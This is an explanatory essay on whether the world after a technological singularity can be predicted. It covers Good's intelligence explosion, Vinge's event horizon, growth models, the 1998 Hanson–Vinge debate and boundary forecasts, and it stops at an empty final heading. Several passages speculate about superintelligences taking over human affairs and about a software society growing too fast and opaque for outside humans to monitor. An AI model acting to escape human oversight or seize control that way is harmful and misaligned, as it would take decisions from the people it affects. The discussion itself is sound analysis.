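# Forecasting the World After a Technological Singularity: What Can and Cannot Be Predicted

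## What is meant by a singularity, and by an event horizon?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised transition to a world in which superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, sets the course of events. Most accounts of how this might happen rely on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that capability rises very fast. Writers have disagreed for decades about how much people living before the singularity can know about the world after it. Some hold the event horizon thesis, which says that they cannot know what that world will be like. Others think people can still forecast physical limits, broad tendencies and a short list of possible end states, even if they cannot forecast the particulars.

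Mathematicians use "singularity" more narrowly, for a point where a quantity goes to infinity. A growth curve with a singularity reaches infinity at a finite date. People often mix up the two senses, and this causes much of the confusion about what a forecaster can and cannot do after a singularity.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's wall

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build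 one in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a machine able to do AI research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. New ideas may get harder to find faster than the machine researchers improve, or progress may stall because it needs things that extra intelligence does not supply, such as data or chips for experiments. The paper states the condition as an elasticity. With human labour and computing power fixed, self-improvement sustains its own acceleration only if a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to reach a given capability) raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent.

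The idea that the future becomes hard to foresee has a different history from Good's argument, which concerned speed and control. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching a singularity, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge adopted the word in a 1983 opinion piece for *Omni* magazine, comparing the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

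Vinge's best-known image comes from his own work as a science fiction writer. He reported that more and more writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable in the near future. In the essay, the wall describes the trouble novelists had plotting books, so it is fairly weak evidence for a general claim about forecasting. A novel needs characters, motives and daily detail, and those could become impossible to supply long before every other kind of forecast became impossible.

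Vinge had another reason for the wall besides his colleagues' troubles. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. People could follow the thoughts of a fast human mind, given time, but strong superhumanity might leave forecasters with nothing to work from.

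### Where the black-hole comparison fails

In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole. Nothing inside it can escape, not even light, so an outside observer cannot see past it with any instrument. A reference page on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of superintelligence, applies this idea to history with the claim that we cannot see beyond the singularity, just as we cannot see beyond the horizon of a black hole.

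But no signals reach anyone from the future in any case. Nobody in 1900 received reports from 1950. Forecasters have only ever had models that they run forward from the present, and Vinge's complaint is that those models stop working. Models can fail one at a time. A theory of wages might collapse in a world of machine labour while the conservation of energy carries on as before. A physical horizon allows no such selection, because it stops every signal from inside, whatever the signal is about. (Even so, astronomers outside can measure a black hole's mass and spin, so the real thing hides less than the metaphor suggests.)

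A model can also break down because of how it was constructed rather than because of anything in the world. Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Karl Schwarzschild's mathematical description of a black hole, published in 1916, gave infinite values at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the choice of coordinates caused this. Changing the coordinates removes the singularity at the horizon but not the one at the centre. Similarly, a forecaster's model may break down at the arrival of superintelligence because no model could work there, or only because it was the wrong model to use.

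Vinge came to use the comparison loosely. In a talk to a computing conference, Vinge (2005) explained that his singularity did not necessarily involve anything becoming infinite. He took from physics the idea that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier technological advances, which is a much weaker claim than that it is unknowable.

### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were conflating three separate ideas by calling them all "singularity". For each idea, he stated a modest core claim and a strong claim.

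The accelerating change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, observes that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong form of this view holds that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

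The core claim of the event horizon school, which Yudkowsky attributes to Vinge, is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future with better brains will differ in kind. The strong claim is that you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. If the strong claim is right, the future after smarter-than-human intelligence would be absolutely unpredictable. Critics were already disputing this conclusion in 1998.

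Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that gains in intelligence lead to further gains in a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop acts like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence rises rapidly to far above the human level before it meets any physical limit.

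The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone might extend Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099. If the strong event horizon claim is right, this forecast is hopeless because it requires outguessing a superhuman mind. If the strong explosion claim is right, the curve is far too slow, because progress after that point runs at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. Yudkowsky's argument ends there, but the event horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other. If the strong event horizon claim is right, nobody can predict that intelligence will rise sharply after machines pass humans.

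Yudkowsky's version of the event horizon is also stronger than Vinge's. In Yudkowsky's version, the future is "absolutely unpredictable". Vinge's 1993 essay says that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the nature of strong superhumanity, which suggests that he expected at least some guesses to be better than others.

### Fast growth and infinite growth

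"Intelligence explosion" has no settled meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to mean AI compressing years of advances into months or less. Ord's paper shows that these definitions differ widely.

Let $A$ stand for some measure of AI capability. A common model of the feedback loop makes the rate of growth depend on $A$ raised to a power $r$:

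$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

To find out when $A$ becomes infinite, add up the time that each small gain takes, from the starting level $A_0$ upward:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{kA^r}$$

If $r$ is greater than 1, the sum is $A_0^{1-r}/\big(k(r-1)\big)$, which is finite, so capability becomes infinite on a definite date. For example, if $r = 2$, $k$ and $A_0$ are both 1, and time is measured in years, capability reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months, 8 after ten and a half months, and infinity at the end of the year. If $r$ is exactly 1, the sum is infinite and growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. If $r$ is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential.

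In this family of equations, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. If $A$ grows at the rate $A \log A$ instead, the sum of its doubling times increases without limit, so capability never becomes infinite. It still rises very fast. Starting from 2, it squares about every eight months, going to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in under three years.

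| Rate of growth | Path over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{A}$ | quadratic | No |
| $A$ | exponential | No |
| $A \log A$ | doubly exponential | No |
| $A^{1.001}$ | faster than any exponential, then vertical | Yes |
| $A^2$ | hyperbola, then vertical | Yes |

Although Kurzweil is associated with the word "singularity", he preferred the $A \log A$ form. Ord quotes him as finding it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

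Infinity becomes even harder to reach once the model includes what Ord calls the generation time, the length of one round of improvement, in which one AI system helps to build the next. If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit in before a given date. Each adds a finite gain, however large, so the total stays finite. Infinity therefore requires rounds that shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described such a case in 1985. Machine researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those faster computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

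Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing better pretraining (the main phase of training a large model) takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades. He is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite, and he expects something to stop the process before $t^*$. He finds it plausible that growth starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates as machines take over the research, settles into a much faster exponential, and then levels off at some ceiling.

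None of this settles whether the world afterwards is knowable. Anyone who knows $k$, $r$ and $A_0$ can calculate the date on which a hyperbola goes vertical. An infinity can also be harmless. In Ord's example, a system's average time between failures goes to infinity on the day the system becomes fully reliable, while its success rate merely reaches 100 percent. And growth can be dangerous without an infinity. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

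Close to the threshold, tiny differences in the growth law decide whether a process explodes, and measurements of intelligence are rough. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the law, nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited stretch. This uncertainty concerns how high capability will go, and how soon. The event horizon thesis is about what a smarter mind would do with its capability, which the growth curve does not help predict.

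As of November 2026 the loop is running, but its strength is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that it would sustain itself if one extra point on the capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9 percent and thought it was rising. Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold has not been reached but is probably near, though they cite the same calculation. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown.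 According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that AI manages far shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply.

### Outcomes and boundaries

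Whether the world after a singularity is predictable depends on the kind of prediction. An outcome forecast gives a probability to one specific state of the world, such as "There is a 20 percent chance that a single government will rule the whole Earth in 2100." A boundary forecast gives a probability that the outcome will lie inside a stated range or set, such as "It is at least 99 percent likely that in 2100 no probe launched from Earth after today will be more than 75 light-years away." The probe forecast is based on the speed of light, which limits any probe regardless of who launches it, what engine it uses, or what it is for, so making the forecast requires no insight into a superhuman mind.

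A forecast of "somewhere between extinction and paradise" is safe but useless, so any fair scoring has to reward a narrow range as well as a correct one. Limits taken from physics tend to be too wide. Ord notes that an intelligence explosion might stall far below the limits of intelligence itself because of limits in the available chips, algorithms or training data. A boundary at the physical limit would then be correct but very loose.

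Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2003 he still thought the range reasonable. He was more tentative about what would follow the singularity, and in the 2005 talk he compared himself to a tadpole speculating on wetlands management. He still guessed that plenty of unpleasant jobs would remain for creatures of about human intelligence.

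The strong event horizon claim would have to rule out both that guess and the probe forecast. A defender could reply that a superintelligence might find a mistake in our physics. That is a reason to be 99 percent confident in the probe forecast instead of 100 percent, but it hardly makes the probe's distance absolutely unpredictable.

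## Why might the world after it be unknowable?

People who think the world after a singularity is unknowable usually rely on three arguments, which they often mix. The first is that the world will stop following its old regularities. This may be what characters in a Vinge story, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, mean when they call the singularity "a place where extrapolation breaks down". The second is that human minds are too limited to understand the new world. The same characters say that the new models "are beyond our intelligence". The third comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in the 1950s, without superintelligence in mind, that nobody can predict future discoveries and that the course of history depends on them.

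Much of the best criticism comes from a discussion in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about Vinge's idea wandered too much to examine it properly. As Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and for two weeks in September the debate moved to Extropians, an email list for enthusiasts of radical future technology. Vinge noticed that the commentators were unusual, because most people he talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. The commentators mostly didn't dispute that possibility and objected instead to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

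### The goldfish argument

Vinge said that people would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand people. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Goldfish cannot understand people, because people are so much more intelligent.
2. A superintelligence will be as far above people as people are above goldfish.
3. So people cannot understand a superintelligence.
4. After the singularity, superintelligences will set the course of events, and nobody can forecast the doings of a mind they cannot understand.
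5. So nobody can forecast the world after the singularity.

Hanson objected to the explanation in premise 1. On his account, goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, and the size of the gap has little to do with it. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. He placed people in the first group, along with anything smarter than people, and goldfish in the second. He pointed out that some quite stupid computer programs can take in almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail, and that a group of people can often understand an idea that is too big for any one of them. So he saw no "sharp horizon" ahead, and expected our view of the future to fade into a fog of possibilities, as it always has.

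Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made a similar argument using computers. A machine with 16 megabytes of memory can hold things that one with 4 kilobytes cannot, but both are the same kind of machine, while a wristwatch is a different kind. Sullivan saw no reason to believe in minds that differ from human minds the way a computer differs from a wristwatch, though he admitted that if he was wrong, he might never find out.

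This seriously weakens premise 1, but it helps forecasters less than it appears to. Hanson's slow program understands because somebody explains things to it. A superintelligence might one day explain itself to a committee of patient humans, who might follow. Forecasters working before the singularity have no superintelligence to question or explanation to study, so they have to come up with the relevant concepts themselves.

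Premise 2 requires a single scale that ranks goldfish, people and superintelligences. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject such scales in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in unfamiliar combinations. If they are right, "as far above us as we are above goldfish" has no clear meaning. But a mind with such a mix of abilities might be harder to predict than a uniformly cleverer person, because forecasters couldn't reason by analogy with clever people.

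The argument does not need the scale. Shanahan (2012) starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Shanahan reads this to mean that understanding requires a shared form of life, which includes an organism's biology, values and culture, and we do not share a lion's. An AI that had redesigned itself to be much more capable would be even harder to understand. Hanson's reply about general language does not answer this version, because Wittgenstein's lion can already talk.

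Zoologists nevertheless predict lions fairly well. They know roughly what a lion will hunt and when it will sleep, without sharing its form of life. This is a problem for premise 4, which treats understanding a mind and forecasting its behaviour as the same thing. Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the debate on the email list, made the point with insects. A butterfly has no understanding of people, but its instinct to avoid large animals works on them too. Lice and cockroaches have done very well out of living with humans. Their built-in models leave out nearly everything about human life and still get right the few things that matter to a louse. Finney thought people might likewise draw some simple and correct conclusions about posthumans. (Insects acquired those instincts through many generations of trial and error, however, and forecasters may get only one singularity.)

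The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the same distinction for posthumans. People might be unable to imagine what a posthuman's experiences feel like, just as goldfish can't imagine what a human's feel like, but they could still predict much of what posthumans do. He was confident, for example, that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

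### When people no longer decide

Yudkowsky, one of the 13 commentators, attacked forecasts from a different direction. He was much more extreme then than in his later writing. His argument does not depend on how well people can understand a superior mind:

1. Forecasts about society rest on regularities that people have observed in human societies.
2. Those regularities have causes, such as human biology and the bargains that mortal creatures strike with one another.
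3. After the singularity, superintelligences will run things and those causes will stop operating.
4. So the regularities will lapse, and forecasts based on them will be worthless.

Yudkowsky traced people's default assumptions back to evolution, large-scale physics and "mortal game theory", and wrote that none of these would survive. He proposed testing any argument about life after the singularity by asking whether you could program it into a blank-slate AI. Such an AI would have no human background to fill the gaps, so a forecaster would have to state every assumption that is usually left unstated. His answer to the question of what life would be like afterwards was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

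Economists call the general form of this argument the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who published it in 1976. Governments had been using statistical relationships from past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that these relationships depended on how people behaved under the old policies, so a new policy could change the relationships the forecast relied on.

The standard example is the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. Suppose that unemployment $u$ depends on how far inflation $\pi$ exceeds the inflation that people expect, $\pi^e$, with all three in percent:

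$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Suppose inflation averages 2 percent for years, and people expect 2 percent. When it happens to reach 4 percent, unemployment falls from 5 percent to 4. An economist studying the records sees that two extra points of inflation go with one point less unemployment, and advises the government to hold inflation at 4 percent permanently. The government does so, but people learn to expect 4 percent inflation, and unemployment returns to 5 percent. The records accurately described a world in which nobody was trying to exploit the pattern.

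Lucas wanted economists to build models on things that stay fixed when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them. A singularity would radically change the technology and might replace the people whose preferences were in the model. Forecasters would then have to look for something more basic that stays fixed.

Yudkowsky claimed that no forecast would hold after the singularity, but he contradicted this by making several in the same piece. He expected machines to turn the Earth and the Sun into computing elements, which assumes that computation will still require matter and that superintelligences will want more of it. He also predicted that the change would be rapid, complete and good.

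Hanson had already had a version of this argument in July 1998 with Dan Clemmensen, a member of the Extropians list. He told Clemmensen that people knew more about 2098 than their ancestors had in 1898, and would know still more in ten years. He thought knowledge of the far future improved gradually, and he saw no point beyond which it fell to nothing. He said the best banking experts already knew things relevant to banking after the singularity, and he offered one of his own papers as a set of mathematical predictions about life after it.

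Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, found Hanson's paper well reasoned but challenged its assumptions that superintelligences would want to expand and that there would be more than one. If every superintelligence worked out, by examining itself, that all of them would want to merge, banking would be irrelevant, because a single mind would have nobody to lend to.

Clemmensen's examples show that a forecast can easily depend on an assumption nobody has checked, but they don't show that the future is unknowable. The question of whether there will be one superintelligence or many has only a few possible answers, and a forecaster can work out what follows from each. Assigning probabilities to them is difficult because there are no past singularities to count.

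Other commentators doubted premise 3. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, thought it far from certain that superintelligent machines would take over everything people care about. He noted that Richard Feynman, for all his intelligence, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can both claim to dominate the Earth because they mostly need different things from it, and machines might also settle in a niche that people do not use. Humanity would then be as predictable as before in the parts of life that people still ran. Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, thought that even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and did not think that all the old rules would disappear overnight, or even within years.

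Vinge liked the bacteria comparison and granted that humans and superhumans might live side by side. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but warned that some second-rate and third-rate superhumans might still remain in human territory. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had raised the idea that the new minds would keep depending on everyone else. Vinge disagreed and expected them to have their own infrastructure soon. Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on how quickly machines could do without human suppliers, and neither side had much evidence about that.

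### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking the idea that history follows laws which scholars could discover and use for prophecy. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he reasoned as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

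Premise 2 rests more on logic than on how bad people are at forecasting. Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that a neighbour will invent the wheel. When his listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub, and so invents the wheel himself.

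Popper thought the same logic applied to every scientific predictor, including calculating machines and societies of predictors working together. If he was right, a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries either. The limit of its foresight would lie at a more advanced state of knowledge than ours, but it might be closer in time because the superintelligence would be learning so fast.

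New knowledge also changes what people think is worth forecasting. The commentator Alexander Chislenko observed that forecasters first plotted population growth, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computer power. They dropped the first two when growth slowed, and dropped space before it had time to slow. He thought people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. Vinge agreed, but thought computer power deserved special attention because of its plausible link to superhuman intelligence.

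Premise 2 holds for the content of future discoveries, which nobody can state in advance, but people can sometimes predict that a discovery will come. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to sequence human DNA within fifteen years. They finished in 2003, apart from some gaps, though nobody in 1990 could have written the sequence down. Popper also allowed for more prediction than his conclusion suggests. He accepted predictions in the social sciences that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and he ruled out historical forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome.

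His argument also does not depend on superintelligence. It applied in 1900 as much as it does now, so by itself it cannot establish a horizon at any particular date.

### Is this different from ordinary unpredictability?

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar whom Hanson had invited in 1998, later pressed this objection on his blog. He wrote that if a singularity is a point past which nobody can predict, then the stock market is a never-ending singularity, and so is most of the weather. Futurists are notoriously bad at prediction anyway, so an unpredictable future would be nothing new. In the comments he added that few people in the 1440s imagined a society in which most people could read, and few in the early 1950s foresaw daily life after the sexual revolution.

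The writer Gwern Branwen replied under the post that people know a lot about markets and weather. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, and extreme swings are more common than a bell curve would imply. Scientists argue over whether the planet will warm by a few degrees, but nobody thinks it could warm by a million. Tomorrow's share price is unpredictable within a range that people have measured many times, whereas nobody has measured a range for the world after a singularity.

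Szabo's historical cases support his argument better than the stock market does. In the 1440s nobody had a measured range for the effects of printing, and people had to make sense of each change as it came. If a singularity differs from the spread of literacy, it differs in speed and size. Those differences may be enormous, but a singularity still would not be the first event that people could not foresee.

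Branwen thought that unless people made some effort to steer the outcome, they could do no better than treat the possibilities past the singularity as equally likely. Nielsen had argued in 1998 that people could do better. He said that a future is predictable to the extent that its possibilities are not equally probable. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely.

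Information theory gives Nielsen's idea a number. The uncertainty in a set of possibilities with probabilities $p_i$ is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and for any fixed list of possibilities $H$ is greatest when all of them are equally likely. For a race between two candidates at even odds it is 1 bit. If you gave Clinton a 90 percent chance, it was about 0.47 bits, so your evidence had removed slightly more than half of the uncertainty. Complete ignorance is an extreme case on this measure. To be completely ignorant about the world after a singularity, a forecaster would have to find no possibility any likelier than another, and Nielsen thought that limits from physics and computing already ruled some out. He was much less sure that anyone could say much about social and political institutions, which are hard enough to forecast today.

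Nielsen's measure suits an election, which has a list of candidates, but it is hard to apply when most of the possible outcomes are unknown. In a thread called *Re: The Singularity*, one member of the Extropians list argued that Vinge's real worry was being unable to imagine the possibilities at all. People in 1798 could not predict 1898, the member wrote, but Benjamin Franklin had already thought of cryonics, the preservation of the dead for later revival. Science-fiction writers expect their projections to be wrong, but having nothing to project would be much worse. When most of the possibilities are missing from a list, the only sensible way to assign probabilities is to reserve a large share for "something else".

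The 1998 discussion is some evidence of how short the list is. Mitchell Porter, one of the commentators, proposed collecting every singularity scenario, finding the questions on which they differed, and making each question an axis of a large grid. Each cell would hold one combination of answers, and an empty cell would point to a future that nobody had worked out yet. Although Vinge had reported an opaque wall across the future, he found this idea attractive and remarked that for a science-fiction writer almost every cell would have stories in it. But the grid would only cover questions that somebody had thought to ask. A grid made in 1440, for example, might have included the price of books but not the Reformation.

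### What Vinge gave up, and what Hanson did

Vinge replied to his critics with a milder version of his claim, which he considered very credible. It held that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for some years, and that such intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's point about general language. He still had an intuition in favour of the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

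He even described a superhuman that people could imagine quite well. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious. A superhuman might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, but vastly greater unconscious powers that supply it with conclusions. From the outside, it would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

Bostrom had another reason for wanting Vinge to back away from the claim of unpredictability. He took this to mean that it is impossible to know what the world will be like after the singularity, which is a much stronger claim than that we know little about it now. If people believed the stronger claim, he argued, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate the effects of anything they did.

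If nothing can be known about the world after the singularity, as the strong claim holds, we have little basis for steering toward a better outcome. The claim may still be true, since steering might really be pointless. A person who accepted it could still prefer the familiar world and try to delay the singularity, but she would have no basis for choosing between two ways of going through it.

Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way. Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition were slow, such speculation would be a matter of life and death.

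Hanson (1998) then made his own concessions in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, written on 7 September. He wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and he found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". He granted that more advanced technologies might allow styles of thinking radically different from ours. He also accepted that people may find it very hard to envision what their descendants will become after a billion years of improving technology.

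Hanson saw the remaining dispute as one about timing. Most people would agree that the world could become very hard to imagine over a billion years. Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines, because faster minds make faster progress. Hanson answered that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had since become vastly faster without speeding up progress much. If timing is the real disagreement, both men accepted that the world could eventually become very hard to imagine.

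On 16 September, Vinge (1998) repeated his two points in *Singularity: Vinge responds* and said that they left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. He still ranked several routes to it by likelihood, with a very sudden takeoff as the most likely. Hanson (1998), replying under the same title, gave up the argument. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about how fast those changes would come, which left no claim specific enough to argue over.

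### Outsiders and participants

Whether there is a horizon may depend on the observer. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagined a society of software minds running on ever more powerful computers and compared what they would experience with what ordinary biological humans would see.

In one of Hutter's cases, a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers. At first the humans outside can record what the software minds do and study it in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Eventually their recording equipment becomes too slow, and they can measure only rough statistical or thermal properties. Hutter thought that by then they might not connect the process with intelligence, and might see it only as an interesting physical phenomenon, like a black hole observed from a safe distance.

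He supported this with a result from information theory. A fully compressed file looks like random noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. An advanced software society would have good reasons to compress its information, so the cleverer it became, the more it might look like noise to outsiders.

The software minds might notice nothing unusual. If the extra computing power speeds up their thoughts and their surroundings equally, life feels the same as before. Those able to observe the outside world would see it slow down. In the extreme, outsiders would see noise, so neither group would witness an intelligence explosion. Hutter called his scenarios caricatures, but he thought the main conclusion held for messier cases.

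Hutter still thought some things about the software society could be predicted. Where many minds compete for limited computing power, those that want more of it should tend to acquire it and spread, so he expected competition for resources to shape the society whatever goals its first members had. Hutter's horizon also hides the society's physical effects much less than it hides what the minds are saying to each other. Outsiders who cannot read a single message may still be able to estimate how much power the computers use from the heat they give off.

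Some of the 1998 commentators hoped to go through the singularity themselves. Sullivan thought that people at the leading edge of change would keep updating their ideas as it happened, and he found it implausible that they would stop understanding it. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might see the singularity as an ordinary horizon, which moves ahead as you approach it. But he questioned whether that would still be the same person, since an embryo also grows into a child, and we would hardly say that the embryo had seen further. Whoever is right, the event horizon thesis concerns what people can know before the singularity, when everyone is still outside it.

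### What survives

The goldfish argument still holds as a claim about the inner lives of superintelligences. People may never grasp what such a mind experiences or follow its thoughts in detail, and humans may not come up with some important concepts in time. But to conclude that the world would be unforeseeable, the argument's defenders would also have to show that people cannot predict what they do not understand, and the examples of the lions and the lice count against that.

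Actual forecasts are most vulnerable to the argument that past regularities may no longer hold. If people stop making the decisions, a century-long trend in wages, birth rates or votes is not by itself evidence about the future. The forecaster also has to identify what causes the trend and give a reason to think that cause will still operate. Many familiar predictions fail this test. The forecast that computers will still need energy passes easily, and the forecast that rival superintelligences will trade with each other might pass if rivals exist.

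Popper's argument still rules out any forecast whose result depends on the content of an undiscovered idea. It also helps us estimate how far ahead we can see through Hanson's fog. Suppose forecasts of some technology usually hold for about ten years before new discoveries make them wrong. If machines made those discoveries ten times faster, the same forecasts would hold for about one year.

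## What is the difference between forecasting a boundary and forecasting an outcome?

Some forecasts do not depend on what anyone will discover or want. If a ship leaves Lisbon at noon and can do at most 30 kilometres an hour, then at noon the next day it will be within 720 kilometres of the port. A coastguard can draw a circle with that radius, which is a boundary forecast, without knowing where the captain is going. To predict the ship's position inside the circle, which is an outcome forecast, the coastguard would have to know the captain's plans.

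### Cells and sets

Suppose a forecaster asks two questions about the year 2100: whether none, one or several governments will rule the Earth, and whether the world will use more energy than it does today. The answers divide the possible futures into six cells. An outcome forecast puts a probability on one cell, such as a single government with higher energy use. A boundary forecast puts a probability on a set of cells $B$, which is the sum of the probabilities of the cells $\omega$ in it:

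$$P(B) = \sum_{\omega \in B} P(\omega)$$

A set is therefore always at least as probable as any cell inside it. More usefully, a forecaster can know the set's total probability without knowing how it is divided among the cells. The coastguard can be nearly certain that the search target is inside the circle without knowing how likely it is to be in any particular square kilometre.

A boundary forecaster can also include futures that nobody has thought of, which have no cell in a grid like Porter's, by defining the set by a property instead of a list. For example, "no probe more than 75 light-years away" covers any future that obeys relativity.

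The line between the two kinds of forecast depends on how finely you divide the futures. "A single government will rule the Earth" is an outcome if the forecaster lists it as one possibility, but a boundary if the list separates democracies, empires and a machine administration. In practice, a boundary forecaster has to argue that nothing outside a set of possibilities will happen, while an outcome forecaster has to argue that one possibility inside the set is more likely than the others.

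Many forecasts combine a boundary with an outcome. Bostrom was confident that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Relativity sets the upper limit of that range, but the lower end depends on the superintelligence wanting to spread, which no law of physics requires.

### What detail costs

Imagine a story in which a company automates its own research, a government takes the company over, a rival state steals the system, and so on for ten steps. Say that each step is 80 percent likely, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

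$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

or about 11 percent. Every step looked like a good bet, and the story still goes wrong somewhere almost nine times in ten. To give it even odds, each step would have to be about 93 percent likely.

People often judge a detailed forecast more likely than a general one, because detail makes a story easier to picture. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, even though both events can't happen unless the suspension does.

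Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. At even odds for each stage, Trump's chance came to about 2 percent, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky has called this method the multiple-stage fallacy, and one problem with it is that the stages are not independent. A candidate who survives the first three is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so the later probabilities should rise.

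Showing that a detailed scenario is improbable also doesn't show that its ending is improbable, because many scenarios can lead to the same ending. Suppose twenty mutually exclusive scenarios each have a 4 percent chance, and all of them end with machines doing most paid work. That ending then has at least an 80 percent chance.

### How to score a range

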